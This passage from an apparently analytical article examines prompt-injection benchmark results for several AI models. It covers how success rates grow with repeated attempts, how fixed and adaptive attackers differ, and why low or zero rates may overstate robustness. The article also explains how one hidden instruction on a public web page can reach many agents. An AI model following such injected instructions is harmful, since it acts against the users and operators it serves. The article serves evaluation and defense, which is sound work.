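| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed set | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% | 7 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the figures for Opus 4.6 without safeguards come from VentureBeat. Every reported rate is lower than the one the formula gives. Rounding doesn't explain the difference even for Opus 5, because a one-attempt rate between 0.15% and 0.25% would give 2.2% to 3.7% after 15 attempts.

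The Opus 4.5 results cover three attempt counts, which is enough to test simple explanations. One explanation is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Such variation also produces the power laws seen in Best-of-N. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the predicted success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which almost exactly match the reported rates.

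Correlated attempts explain the series nearly as well. Suppose all scenarios are equally vulnerable, but the attacker has only 21 attacks and picks one at random each time. Each attack has a 4.7% chance of working in a given scenario, and repeating an attack in the same scenario always gives the same result. The predicted rates are 4.7%, 32% and 63%.

For a defender, the first explanation means that 37% of scenarios are safe from this kind of attack, while the second means that no scenario is safe and the curve levels off only because the attacker has run out of ideas. Three success rates aren't enough to show which explanation is correct, but a breakdown by scenario and attack could be.

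A success rate above the formula's prediction would be more informative. When attempts are independent and each scenario has a fixed chance of success, differences between scenarios can only lower the average, by Jensen's inequality, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more slowly as p increases. A higher rate therefore means that later attempts had better odds or that the attempts complemented one another.

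Attempts can complement each other even when none of them uses the result of an earlier one. The fixed set has about 40 attacks per scenario. If two of the 40 work, 15 random draws with repeats allowed include a working attack 54% of the time. If all 15 attacks must be different, this rises to 62%.

But a shortfall doesn't rule out learning. Suppose half of all scenarios can never be broken. In the other half, the first attempt succeeds 6% of the time, and the chance rises by two percentage points after each failure. The one-attempt rate is 3%. After ten attempts at each scenario, the attacker has broken 40% of them, well above the formula's 26%. After 100 attempts, it has broken 50%, far below the formula's 95%. A report that gave only the one-attempt and 100-attempt rates would not show that the attacker had learned.

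The success rate at each attempt, counting only scenarios not yet broken, would be more informative. A rise in that rate, as in the PAIR results on Mistral, would suggest that the attacker is learning, unless it deliberately saved its best attacks for last.

### Why testers fix the attacks and the budget

Cost is one reason to limit a test. Franco gave up on running PAIR against Fable 5.1 after the first attempt used up the available credit. A search with 96 queries per request could need about 750,000 target queries for the whole test set, not counting calls to the attacker and scorer.

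Fixed attacks are also easier to repeat. An adaptive attacker is usually a language model, and testers want to replace it when a stronger one comes out. Franco replaced the attacker between rounds and could no longer tell how much of the change in success rates came from the target. A fixed set of attacks with a fixed k avoids this problem when a developer compares one release with the next.

Developers have to change even a fixed test once models do too well on it. Anthropic retired its previous Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It chose the new benchmark partly for separating models better at low attempt counts. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI, whose latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI responded by training a model that searches for new attacks automatically.

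### What a low rate supports

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence that Opus 5 resists this set of attacks better than Opus 4.8 does within 15 attempts. It is weaker evidence about attacks designed for Opus 5, because the benchmark kept attacks that worked on several models and so probably excluded those that exploit a weakness only one model has.

A low success rate for fixed attacks does not limit how often an adaptive attacker can succeed. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic calls reliance on static benchmarks a common pitfall and runs adaptive tests alongside them. Google DeepMind (2025) found that basic defenses for Gemini looked promising against non-adaptive attacks, and designed further tests around adaptive ones.

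The rate also applies only to the setting tested. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time with a graphical interface, and 57.1% of the time when safeguards were on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

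A measured success rate of zero has the same limits. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those were a random sample of the situations that matter, the same attacker could still succeed in up to 2.3% of such situations, at 95% confidence. A different attacker might succeed more often. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which would mean that every other known benchmark gave the model a perfect score.

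A low success rate is also less reassuring if an attacker can make many attempts. Anthropic describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which is a claim about effort. For prompt injection, more attempts may take almost no extra effort, because one hidden instruction on a public page reaches every agent that reads it. If an attack works 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read the page, about 20 of them will follow the instruction.
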